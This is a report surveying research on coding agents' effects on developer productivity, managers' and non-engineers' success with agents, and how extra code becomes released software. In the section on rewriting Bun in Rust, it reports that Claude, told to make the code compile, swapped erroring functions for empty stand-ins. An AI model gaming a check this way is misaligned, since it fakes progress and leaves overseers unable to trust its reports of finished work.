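More active developers gain less in percentage terms but add more commits. Developers in the least active quarter made 0.4 commits a week before they adopted an agent that works alongside a person, and a 217% rise takes that to about 1.3. Developers in the most active quarter went from about 21 commits a week to about 34. With the agents, the most active quarter went from making about 50 times as many commits as the least active to about 26 times as many, but the gap between them widened from about 20 commits a week to about 32.

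Both descriptions are correct. The ratio is the figure to use for judging whether AI is narrowing the gap between developers, while an employer who needs a certain amount of software built would care more about the extra output. The bracketed figures are approximate because the percentages are averages of individual changes, and a few very large changes among people who started near zero can pull the average up. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, one developer goes from 1 commit to 2 and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, although total output rises by only about 11%.

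Developers who look inactive in the data aren't necessarily inexperienced. The counts come from public projects on GitHub, so a principal engineer at a bank, whose work is all private, might appear among the least active. Demirer and colleagues also found that Claude Code raised its users' own commits by 199%, against 43% for GitHub's equivalent agent. They suggest that Claude Code may attract more sophisticated coders who would gain more from any tool, but they can't separate this from the possibility that Claude Code is simply the better product.

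Long practice with the tool doesn't seem to explain the gains either. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the effect on output rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Demirer and colleagues conclude that better models raised output more than developers' learning did.

### Getting the code accepted

Commits are useful only if the project keeps them. In *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding*, Asdaque, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied 22,953 pull requests that 1,719 people made with coding agents. They divided each person's lifetime commits by the age of their GitHub account and split the group at the median. They call all of them vibe coders, though many will have read the generated code.

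The less experienced half of the developers submitted larger pull requests than the more experienced half, with 2.15 times as many commits and 1.47 times as many changed files. Reviewers accepted these pull requests 31% less often and wrote 4.52 times as many comments on them, and the requests stayed open 5.16 times as long. Even for documentation, where there is less to break, reviewers accepted 75% of the less experienced half's requests and 93% of the more experienced half's.

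Asdaque and colleagues then read the 15 most discussed requests to add a feature from the less experienced half. In one, the developer kept adjusting time limits and resubmitting because the code ran into limits on the project's test servers that the developer probably couldn't reproduce on their own computer. In another, the feature worked but didn't fit the project's privacy rules. Conditions like these depend on how a particular project runs its systems, so coding agents often miss them.

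The researchers compared only people who used agents, so they can't say who gained most from using one. Reviewers may also have accepted less from inexperienced contributors before agents existed, since experienced contributors have always had an easier time getting code approved. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of experience would count a skilled developer who rarely posts code on GitHub as inexperienced.

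Still, their measure is close to the one Demirer and colleagues used, and the two findings are consistent. Reviewers are most reluctant to accept agent-written code from developers like those whose commits grew by the largest percentage. Some of that growth may not represent more work. If less active developers need more than twice as many commits to finish a pull request, counting commits will exaggerate what they achieved.

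Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, ranked developers within each project by how many of its pull requests they had written or reviewed. They classified the top fifth as core developers and the rest as peripheral. Their 9,427 agent pull requests came from 390 core developers and 1,311 peripheral ones.

Core and peripheral developers used agents at similar rates, though a few peripheral developers used them far more than anyone else. Core developers mainly used agents to write documentation and tests, whereas peripheral developers used them evenly across bugs, features, documentation and tests. In both groups, about 74% of accepted pull requests were merged without any change to the agent's code. Peripheral developers were more likely to merge agent-written code without running any automated checks, and core developers were more likely to wait until the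 code had passed them.

A person can accept a lot of an agent's code because it is good or because they haven't tested it. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites an earlier count in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code. It points out that a high acceptance rate doesn't show whether a project becomes more productive over several months, or whether its code gets worse as these changes build up.

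Feng, Yun and Wang (2026), in *From Junior to Senior*, spoke to ten engineers with at most a year of full-time work and ten with at least five years. They gave the juniors 30 minutes with Cursor to fix a fault in a web application. The fault was based on a senior engineer's account of a real failure, and the researchers hid the error messages that would have pointed to it. On familiar work, juniors and seniors both gave AI small, specific tasks. On unfamiliar work, the juniors tended either to rely too heavily on the agent or to correct its mistakes without much sense of what was wrong, while the seniors described using it for ideas or minor chores. The seniors didn't attempt the debugging task, so the study describes the groups' different habits but can't show how much either group gained.

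### How the results fit together

In METR's first trial, developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the work to take. Measuring their productivity in lines of code would therefore have shown a large gain. Becker and colleagues point out that AI-written code can be longer without doing anything more, and that developers can split the same work into more pieces.

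Developers can also finish more tasks in a week even when individual tasks take longer. If an agent needs 40 minutes to make a change, the developer can spend that time reviewing another agent's work. METR would record a slower task, Sarkar would record more merged changes, and both measurements would be correct. Working in parallel like this probably matters more now than it did in early 2025, when agents needed closer supervision.

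How often a developer accepts an agent's code is a less direct measure of how much the developer gains. Suppose a senior accepts 53 of every 100 changes that an agent proposes and a junior accepts 50. Each accepted change would have taken the senior half an hour alone and takes 20 minutes with the agent, including checking, which saves ten minutes. Each would have taken the junior three hours alone and takes 50 minutes with the agent, which saves more than two hours. Leaving aside the time both lose on rejected changes, the senior saves about nine hours in total and the junior more than a hundred, even though the senior uses the agent better.

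If a colleague has to spend an hour correcting each of the junior's changes, the team keeps a little over half of the time saved. Asdaque and colleagues' figures on review comments suggest that reviewers do lose time this way, though the study counted comments and days, not hours of work.

The studies also define experience differently. Cui and colleagues measured it by seniority and time in the company, Sarkar by years of work, Cynthia and colleagues by a person's place in one project, and Demirer and colleagues by recent activity. A developer with 15 years of work who changed jobs last month would be a veteran in Sarkar's study but a recent hire by Cui and colleagues' measure of time in the company. The difference matters because years of work teach a developer to describe tasks clearly and spot bad code, which should make agents more useful. But a developer who knows one project well can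 do its tasks quickly by hand, which leaves an agent less time to save.

If so, the developers who gain most may be experienced people working on something unfamiliar, because they have the judgement to direct an agent but would be slow without one. Interviewed about Sarkar's findings for LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), Python programmer Alex Fazio said that AI had made him useful in programming languages he couldn't otherwise have worked in, though this is one programmer's impression. None of these studies tested the idea properly by timing junior and senior developers on both familiar and unfamiliar code, with and without an agent.

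## How well do managers and other non-engineers do with coding agents?

Managers and other people outside software get working results from a coding agent nearly as often as software workers do on tasks they choose themselves. How well a person understands the task makes a bigger difference than their occupation. Anthropic found both patterns in records of the use of Claude Code, its own coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Figures from other AI companies show people outside software taking up agents quickly, but don't measure the quality of their work.

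### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. In a typical session, the person and the agent went back and forth about four times. The study covers only sessions with a person at the keyboard, so it leaves out automated runs, which account for a substantial share of Claude Code's use.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, another of the company's models, read each transcript and answered a fixed set of questions about it, and the researchers saw only the totals. They checked some answers against records that the software keeps automatically. For example, more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or changing code had added or deleted lines.

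About 56% of sessions involved writing, fixing or testing code. Another 17% involved running software, 14% planning changes or understanding existing systems, and 13% analyzing data or writing documents. Over the seven months, the share of sessions for fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share for data analysis and documents roughly doubled to 20%.

The model guessed each person's occupation from their project files, the documents they mentioned and their vocabulary. Anthropic told it not to treat writing code as a sign that someone was a programmer, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. The model named an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software and data workers were the largest group. Management was among the next largest and was one of the fastest-growing groups outside software.

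The occupations follow a US government list that groups chief executives, marketing managers and heads of computing departments together as management. This group includes both people who used to write code for a living and people who never have. The figures don't show product managers separately.

### Who makes the decisions

The model also listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning and execution. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

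For the online shop's invoice download, the person might decide that business customers need a PDF for each order and that the page must work on a phone. The agent would then choose which files to edit and write the code. This split suits product managers, but planning also includes technical choices that many of them would normally leave to a developer, such as whether to store every invoice or create it again each time a customer asks.

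The agent took about ten actions on average, such as reading a file or running a test, for each message from a person. It took about eight actions per message when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The model then rated how well each person seemed to know the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to check, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them. One message from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice.

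Much of that difference arises because experts do different work. Anthropic adjusted for the type of work, its estimated value, the month, the person's occupation and the version of Claude, and found that each step up the scale added 9% to the actions and 13% to the output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to:

- actions: 1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41, or about 41% more;
- output: 1.13⁴ ≈ 1.63, or about 63% more.

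An expert can therefore hand over more work with each instruction, though the difference is smaller than the raw figures suggest. But these counts don't show whether the person got what they wanted, because an agent can do a lot of work in the wrong direction.

### Expertise matters more than occupation

Anthropic couldn't ask people whether they got what they wanted, so the model judged that from the transcript too. It rated each session as a success, a partial success, a failure or having no clear goal, and the researchers excluded the 7.7% with no clear goal. The model then looked for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, a saved change to the project that matched the request, or the person confirming that the result worked. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the model rated it a success and found at least one piece of this evidence.

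| Group | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Software workers, sessions that produced code | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations, sessions that produced code | 29% | 88% |
| People rated novices at the task | 15% | 77% |
| People rated intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

The gap between occupations is five percentage points, while the gap between novices and people rated intermediate or higher is 13 to 18 points, about three times as large. Going from novice to intermediate adds about 13 points and going from intermediate to expert adds only about five, so a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit.

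Managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large group, slightly above software workers. The ten largest occupational groups were all within seven points of software workers. Success rates rose over the seven months for both software workers and everyone else, but the five-point gap between them stayed the same.

Many successful sessions leave no hard evidence, so the low rates of verified success don't mean that two thirds of developers' sessions failed. The factor of three is also rough. Novices and experts are opposite ends of a scale, whereas each occupational group includes people from across that scale. Anthropic adjusted the expertise figures to compare similar tasks, but describes no such adjustment for the occupation figures.

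Experts also recovered from trouble more often than novices. In sessions with trouble such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experts ran into trouble less often, and usually on harder work. Anthropic suggests in a footnote that this may explain part of the gap in recovery rates, although harder work would normally make experts recover less often.

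### When the code is the subject

Anthropic's accountant knows reconciliation (checking that a company's record of payments matches the bank's) but not Python. The accountant might tell the agent to match payments by amount and reference number, never to match one bank payment to two invoices, and to list whatever is left over. The agent would choose how to read the files and write the script.

The accountant tries the script on January's records, which they have already reconciled by hand. It reports a missing payment of $4,200. The accountant sees that the company sent the money on January 31 and the bank recorded it on February 2, so the payment belongs on a separate list of money in transit. They explain this to the agent, which adds the rule. The accountant didn't need to read the code, because they already knew the right answer. A programmer with no accounting knowledge might have believed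 the report, or loosened the matching rule until the warning disappeared, hiding some real errors as well.

Now suppose some of the online shop's customers are receiving the same order twice. The product manager knows how many have complained and what should have happened. A developer who has maintained the payment code for three years knows that the payment company resends its confirmation whenever the shop's server is slow to reply, and that the shop's code creates a new order for each confirmation.

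The developer tells the agent to record each confirmation and ignore repeats, to leave the refund code alone because it uses the same messages differently, and to test the change by sending one confirmation twice. The product manager could only ask the agent to stop the duplicate orders. A capable agent might also trace them to repeated confirmations, but it might instead cancel any order that matches an earlier one from the same day, even when the customer wanted both.

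The developer is the domain expert here, because the subject is the company's own code. The example of an expert's request in Anthropic's study likewise shows deep knowledge of a project's code and technical setup.

This makes the study's main conclusion harder to interpret. Anthropic concludes that "domain expertise, and not coding proficiency" makes people effective with the tool. But the researchers measured occupation and task expertise, and never measured coding skill separately. Task expertise and coding skill overlap whenever the task is about code. A senior engineer who is new to Rust counts as a beginner because they don't know the language, and an accountant who has programmed as a hobby for ten years counts as someone outside software.

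The figures therefore show that a person's occupation is a weak predictor of how well they will do with coding agents, but not that knowing how to code is of little use. Thorgeirsson and colleagues tested students' computer science knowledge directly and found that those who had more of it built better applications with AI.

The results suggest that developers' clearest advantage is in code they already know, although METR's first trial suggests that an agent may save them little time there.

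### How far to trust the result

Nobody gave the managers and the developers the same tasks, and the managers may have chosen easier ones. For the expertise figures, Anthropic partly addressed this by comparing sessions with the same type of work, subject, month and estimated value, and by separating software workers from others. But Anthropic calls its value estimates coarse, and they come from comparing each session with freelance job postings. Freelance jobs are often self-contained, so their prices may not reflect the difficulty of changing an old, tangled system.

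The managers in the data also chose to use a coding agent, so the figures include little from those who gave up early and nothing from those who never tried. An employer who asked every product manager to build software with an agent could see a much lower success rate.

The guesses about occupation will sometimes be wrong, but this probably matters less. If a fifth of the people labelled as outside software were really developers, and succeeded 34% of the time like other developers, the true rate for the rest would be about 28%, and the gap would be about six points instead of five. Even if half of them were developers, the gap would be ten points, still smaller than the gap between novices and intermediates.

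A more serious problem is that the model rated expertise and success from the same transcript. Someone who asks the agent to run the tests looks more expert, and if the tests pass, that also counts as evidence of success. A bad session can also make a knowledgeable person look like a novice, because people often send vague messages when their work is going badly, and the agent corrects them more.

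A small bias of this kind could produce the whole gap. In a hypothetical 1,000 sessions by people who all know their tasks equally well, 250 end in verified success. If the model labels the person a novice in 10% of those 250 sessions and 20% of the other 750, the "novices" have 25 successes in 175 sessions, or 14%, and everyone else has 225 in 825, or 27%. These rates are close to the real figures of 15% and 28%, but the gap in this example comes entirely from the biased labels.

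Nobody knows whether the model was biased in this way. Anthropic reports that the model's ratings agreed with those of a stronger model in most sessions, but both models could share the same bias. The company also says that sessions may be too long and complex for people to label reliably. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns outside researchers that Claude will judge every conversation when asked to, even when there is little evidence, and recommends adding an option such as "not applicable". The occupation and success ratings had such an option, but the main text of the study describes none for expertise.

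Models can judge some things from transcripts fairly well. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a model read Claude Code transcripts and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. Its estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of METR staff's estimates. That check covered only 34 estimates and tested judgements of time, not of expertise or success.

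Managers' slight lead over software workers may reflect how success was measured. A person's own confirmation counts as hard evidence of success, and Anthropic suggests that managers may be more used to telling whoever did the work that it was what they wanted. It also suggests that skill at managing people may carry over to directing an agent. A footnote adds that the model may have classified people as managers partly by how well they delegated and specified tasks, so some of the "managers" might have other jobs.

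Confirmation is also weak evidence that the work was good or saved any time. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A manager who can't read the code is in a worse position, because they can confirm only what they see on the screen.

Anthropic couldn't check whether anyone used the code afterwards. A prototype that a product manager shows to three customers and then deletes can count as a verified success, and so can a change that a developer's colleagues reverse the following week. Developers' code may be discarded more often, because other people often have to approve it, or less often, because developers know what their colleagues will accept.

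Anthropic also sells the tool, so it benefits if people in every occupation succeed with it. The finding that expertise still helps suits the company too, since professional developers are its main customers. Anthropic has started to let outside researchers choose their own questions to study with its data and publish results that it might not like. In a pilot that began in February 2026, it gave METR totals and summaries from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, and gave two university groups similar data on ordinary chats. But the researchers never saw the conversations, so they too depend on Claude's reading of them. The pilot also left out company accounts, where many managers and developers work side by side.

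The expertise gap is probably real, because laboratory studies of prompting, in which researchers knew beforehand what participants had studied, found a gap in the same direction. Its size is much less certain. The small gap between occupations is good evidence that many people outside software can complete small coding tasks of their own, but only weak evidence that they could take over a developer's work.

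### Non-engineers at OpenAI and elsewhere

People outside software are also adopting OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, with the fastest growth among non-developers. The study compared people with personal accounts, people with company accounts, and OpenAI's own staff.

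The researchers measured use mainly in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. At OpenAI, engineers had moved more than half their AI use from ChatGPT to Codex by January 2026, while legal and recruiting staff had barely begun to switch. Codex's share of use in departments like these reached about 20% by early April and then about 75% within a month. Meanwhile, the company was running training sessions and encouraging staff to use Codex across their work.

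By June 2026, the median employee in OpenAI's legal department was generating 13 times as many output tokens a month as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as many. Johnston and colleagues caution that OpenAI isn't a typical workplace, because its staff know the models well and can use them without limits.

Other companies are well behind. Only about 17% of people with company accounts who used either ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex in the previous four weeks. Among users in legal roles, Codex accounted for 17.6% of all output tokens but only 1.9% of the average user's, so a few heavy users produce much of the Codex output.

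Managers mostly use Codex differently from junior staff. In these companies, managers and executives devoted a larger share of their use to documents and other written work, while people early in their careers and contractors used it especially for writing code. At OpenAI, managers and executives devoted a larger share to collaboration. But at most levels of seniority in companies, the largest share went to engineering operations, meaning the technical work around writing code, and Johnston and colleagues found no neat split in which juniors code and seniors manage.

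The researchers also sorted people by their most common kind of request. For about 7% of Codex users with company accounts, it was product or project management. Some of these people may be developers doing their own planning. A product manager who mostly asked Codex for code would be counted as a developer, so the data can't show how many product managers are building software.

The growth in tokens is a poor measure of how much more these people achieved. Suppose an OpenAI lawyer asked ChatGPT in November to draft a contract clause and got back 500 words. In June, the lawyer asked Codex to compare 40 contracts with the company's standard terms. Codex wrote a script, ran it, fixed a mistake, made notes on each contract and returned a one-page list of differences. It may have generated 20,000 words, 40 times as many as in November, but the lawyer read only the list, and its value depends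 on whether it is accurate.

An agent that fails and starts again also uses more tokens than one that succeeds the first time. If a product manager and a developer both build the invoice download, and the product manager's agent needs five attempts, token counts will make the product manager look like the heavier and more advanced user.

Token counts carry some information, since Anthropic (2026) found that Claude users' more valuable pieces of work tended to use more tokens. But the company estimated the value of the work and did not observe what anyone paid for it, and a link between tasks doesn't mean that a person who uses 13 times as many tokens does 13 times as much useful work. Johnston and colleagues themselves say that counts of users and messages may become less informative as agents spread, and they suggest tracking how complex the tasks are, how long agents run and what they produce.

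Among people with personal accounts, the share who sent Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated those times from the text of the requests, so the increase reflects much larger requests and doesn't measure how often Codex completed them.

### Attempting other people's work

Agents seem to encourage people to try work outside their own field. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, released an agent called Computer in 2026 that can search, write code and produce documents. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski, Yonack and colleagues, 2026) compares how 8,000 people used the search engine and the agent. On average, 59% of their agent requests fell outside their own occupation, compared with 50% of their searches. The difference was largest for people in management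 and entrepreneurship, at 19 percentage points. About 16% of this group's agent requests were in digital technology, the category that includes programming.

The researchers' method of identifying occupations probably exaggerates the difference. They didn't know anyone's job, so they inferred it from the subject each person had searched for most often before using the agent. Searches are bound to match an occupation defined by searches better than requests to the agent do. The method would also count a product manager who searched mostly for programming topics as a technology worker.

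Yang and colleagues found some evidence that people were happy with the results. Signs of dissatisfaction followed 1.3% of requests to the agent and 2.9% of searches. The researchers also estimate that a task that takes 269 minutes with search alone takes 36 minutes with the agent, assuming a person spends ten of those minutes giving directions and checking. The agent would still save time if checking took nearly four hours. But people working outside their field may not know what to check, however much time they have.

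The researchers expect agents to help most with work that is "costly to produce but relatively easy to verify", which fits the laboratory results. They also cite earlier work by Vendraminelli and others, who found that AI assistance didn't close the gap between people trained in an occupation and outsiders. In that work, people guided the assistant step by step, and agents may do better.

OpenAI has also measured how often people use AI for tasks from other occupations, based on their stated jobs. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) analysed more than 800,000 work messages that people in eight occupational groups sent to ChatGPT. Of these, 61.5% concerned tasks that nearly everyone does, such as writing emails, 21.8% concerned the sender's own occupation, and 16.8% concerned another occupation.

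Engineering tasks made up an average of 7.4% of messages from people in other jobs, second only to marketing among tasks borrowed from other occupations. But a common request was for help with faulty computer applications, which people used to take to the IT help desk. Engineers also borrowed tasks from other occupations, in 18.5% of their messages.

People who use ChatGPT for another occupation's work aren't always taking that work from someone. Among people with typical levels of use, those in workplaces with two to five ChatGPT accounts sent a larger share of their messages about other occupations' work (18.9%) than those in workplaces with more than 100 accounts (16.3%). Chin and Richmond suggest that people in small organizations may turn to AI because they have no specialist to ask. If the salesperson at a four-person firm gets ChatGPT to write a script, the firm may have gained a script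 that it would never have paid a developer to write.

Chin and Richmond also couldn't tell from the messages whether a borrowed task went well. They didn't observe whether anyone used the output, how good it was, how much time it saved or whether a specialist reviewed it, and they don't know whether the person could have done the task without AI. Their figures count a designer who publishes an AI-built web page the same as one who passes it to a developer to rewrite.

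## How much of the extra code becomes finished software, and who does the rest?

Only a small part of the extra code has become finished software so far. Developers who adopt AI tools produce many times more code, but publish only about 30% more new software versions. People still do much of the work between writing the code and releasing it to customers. On an established product, most of that work requires a developer, while product managers are strongest at deciding what to build.

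### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues found that the least active developers had the largest percentage gains. To see how far the gains carried through to finished software, they counted each developer's output at six stages, from lines of code to releases, for 11 weeks before the developer adopted a tool and 30 weeks after.

People often try a new tool when they are about to be busy, which would make any tool look effective. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They went back a year because by 2025 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. Output in the two groups followed the same trend until the adopters got their tool. The researchers also ran the comparison on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Docker adopters' commits settled about 23% higher, so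 a burst of activity around adoption can explain only a small part of the 109% rise for agents that work alongside a person.

The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents alongside a person | Agents working alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | about +290% |
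| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | about +180% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +65% | +72% | about +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | about +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | about +30% |

The totals add up effects on different people. The autocomplete figures come from developers who subscribed to GitHub Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures from developers who started using agents in 2025. Agents working alone can't publish a release, so the last row leaves them out.

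AI-written code tends to be wordy, which inflates the first two rows. Wordiness can't explain why releases rose so much less than commits, because a wordy commit still counts as one commit. Developers might have split the same work into more commits, which would widen that gap, but the average commit didn't get shorter.

Releases are an imperfect measure of finished software too. A team that publishes a new version every two weeks could triple the features in each one without publishing more often. The data also cover only public projects, so they miss most of the software that companies write for themselves. The gain in releases was 29% for Claude Code users but close to zero for users of Codex and of the GitHub Copilot agent that works alongside a person. As with commits, that difference may reflect Claude Code's users as much as the tool.

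### More apps, no more use

If developers were finishing much more software, customers should be using more of it. Demirer and colleagues checked this in four app marketplaces. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before mid-2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps, which had been falling for years, recovered from 42,000 a month to about 60,000. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, had no increase.

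The researchers then added up how much use each month's new apps received in their first three months, measured by ratings on Apple's store and downloads elsewhere. The total didn't rise in any marketplace. The share of new apps on Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

Some of the extra apps may still have found users. If the number of new apps doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still rise from 10,500 to 14,000. The researchers can't tell whether the rest failed because they were poor or because people have only so much attention for new apps. Their measure also leaves out improvements to existing apps, which most employed developers work on.

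### The bottleneck formula

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. For the online shop's invoice download, one stage might combine finished code with time spent reviewing it. How much extra code helps depends on how well it can make up for a shortage of reviewing. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can largely replace the other. When σ is near 0, the two are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

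If AI multiplies the incoming work by A and human effort stays the same, the stage's output is multiplied by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the incoming work and 1 − θ is the weight of human effort. The researchers estimate σ at about 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

To see what that implies, take a made-up stage in which code and human effort have equal weights, so θ = 0.5:

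- twice the code: [0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.21, or 21% more output;
- ten times the code: [0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26, or 26% more;
- unlimited code: [0 + 0.5]^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26, or still 26% more.

After the first doubling of code, large gains in output come from more human effort, because extra code adds almost nothing. With ten times the code and twice the effort, output would be about 2.5 times the original.

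The equal weights are only an illustration. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the incoming work has a weight of about 0.75, which raises the limit for one stage to 59%. But each later stage shrinks the gain. Autocomplete users wrote 3.3 times as much code, which works out to about 9% more releases after all the stages, close to the 10% the researchers observed. Unlimited code would also give about 9%.

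The researchers call the model highly stylized, and they fitted it only to the autocomplete of 2022. Agents produced more files, commits and pull requests than the model predicts, presumably because they do some of the later work themselves. A tool that removes half the reviewing could therefore raise output more than one that writes ten times the code. The model also holds human effort fixed, but a developer who types less can review more. In an interview with MIT Sloan, Demirer advised companies to look for the steps where people spend too much time and see whether AI can shorten them.

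### Who does the remaining work

If human effort limits output, a company needs the people who can supply it. For the invoice download, that effort includes the following.

Someone has to review the change before it goes live. The product manager can confirm that the invoice has the customer's address on it and that the button is where people will look. But checking whether a stranger could open the same invoice takes someone who knows how the shop decides who is logged in.

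The new code has to work with the existing code. Suppose the shop's software already has a function that rounds sales tax, and the agent writes another that rounds differently. The invoice and the card payment will sometimes differ by a cent. A developer who knows the project is the most likely to spot the duplicate function, though an accountant may notice the discrepancy.

**Security and operation.** A developer or security specialist has to think about deliberate misuse. When the server becomes very slow on the last day of the month, a developer finds out why, and the product manager may decide whether to switch off the download and what to tell customers.

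Software also needs maintenance. Suppose that a year later, the tax authority requires an extra line on every invoice. An agent may well be able to add it, but somebody still has to know that the rule has changed, that old invoices should stay as they were, and that another program reads the same files. That knowledge could easily be spread across three people.

**Choosing what to build.** The product manager knows from talking to the business customers that they want one file a month, not one for each order. Reviewing the code would not have revealed this. A developer can also learn it by talking to the same customers, and developers who build tools for other developers often know what their users want without asking.

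Most of these jobs tend to go to the developer when a product has many customers and years of old code. Few of them come up on a small internal page.

### Large rewrites with one engineer in charge

Some developers now supply the human effort for work that used to need a team. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes moving all 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a working program, rejects many of the memory mistakes that kept crashing Bun.

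Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each pattern in the old code should look in the new code, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections.

Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for problems and changing the instructions when something went wrong. At one point the copies were overwriting each other's work. Later, when told to get the code to compile, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Someone who knew no programming would have seen the number of errors falling and might have thought the work was going well.

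The rewrite cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year to do it. The rewrite fixed 128 bugs from the old version and introduced 19 known new ones, all since fixed. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a version of Claude that wasn't yet public.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". It was also unusually well suited to agents. The new version had to do what the old one did, so a product manager had nothing to decide. Bun also had more than a million automatic checks that worked equally well on both versions. For most new features, someone still has to decide what to build and write the checks.

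GitHub did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot agent, rebuilding it as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while the team kept publishing releases. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each. Reviewers are unlikely to have read changes that large as closely as ordinary ones, so the team probably relied on the tests for much of the checking.

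One engineer drove most of the GitHub Copilot runtime's migration to Rust, with support from a team, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, according to *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026). Shopify, X and Discord have also begun or finished large rewrites. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes moving a Microsoft product from Python to Rust while customers were using it.

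These projects are the best evidence that a skilled developer can direct a very large amount of AI work, but they are weaker evidence about displacement. Sumner says that nobody would have rewritten Bun without AI, because the team couldn't put off bug fixes for a year. Stephen Toub likewise says in GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), that a rewrite of this size was not practical before agents.

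### Prototypes that others have to maintain

In the opposite case, a product manager builds a feature with AI and other people have to fix it. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Agentics* quotes a commenter who says that Meta and other large companies have been encouraging product managers to code, and who has seen many engineers complain about having to review, debug and repair the results. The same essay quotes Dan McKinnon's advice that product managers at Meta shouldn't spend time changing the live product. He argues that if a feature matters, they should fix the way the company sets priorities, which is their real job.

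The essay's author disagrees. The four people at the author's company, Nori, describe how a product should behave, leave Claude Code running overnight and find a nearly finished product in the morning. The author thinks technical knowledge gives little advantage in software for fewer than 100,000 people with fairly steady use, and would let product managers change internal tools, marketing pages and almost anything a customer sees. But the author would keep them away from Meta's databases, where current models do badly. Nori sells tools for AI development, and its products don't yet need to be highly reliable.

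Both sides offer only anecdotes. Nobody has measured how much time engineers spend repairing product managers' code, or compared it with the time they spend repairing each other's.

Brodzinski (2026), in *When an AI Prototype Turns into a Product*, distinguishes a prototype from a product by whether its makers could throw it away. Once customers pay for something, its makers have to keep it working. Brodzinski's firm, Lunar, builds software for clients and relied heavily on AI for one project. Brodzinski predicted a quick start followed by a sharp slowdown as badly structured code piled up, but this prediction was wrong, at least on that project.

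The trouble appeared in product management instead. When features arrive almost as soon as they are requested, product managers are under pressure to have AI write the specifications too. Brodzinski expects them to stop checking every four-page document, and developers to stop reading the documents once they realise nobody has checked them. The code might then match the specification perfectly but not do what anyone intended.

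### Will agents take over the rest?

In *Coding is NOT solved*, the reliability engineer Alex Ewerlöf (2026) argues that most of the cost of serious software has always come from maintaining it and keeping it reliable, secure and able to handle many users, rather than from writing the code. Ewerlöf lists four kinds of software that people can use without reading the code: personal tools, prototypes that show an idea can work, throwaway scripts whose results are easy to check, and cyberweapons. Mistakes are tolerable in the first three, and cyberweapons are meant to cause harm.

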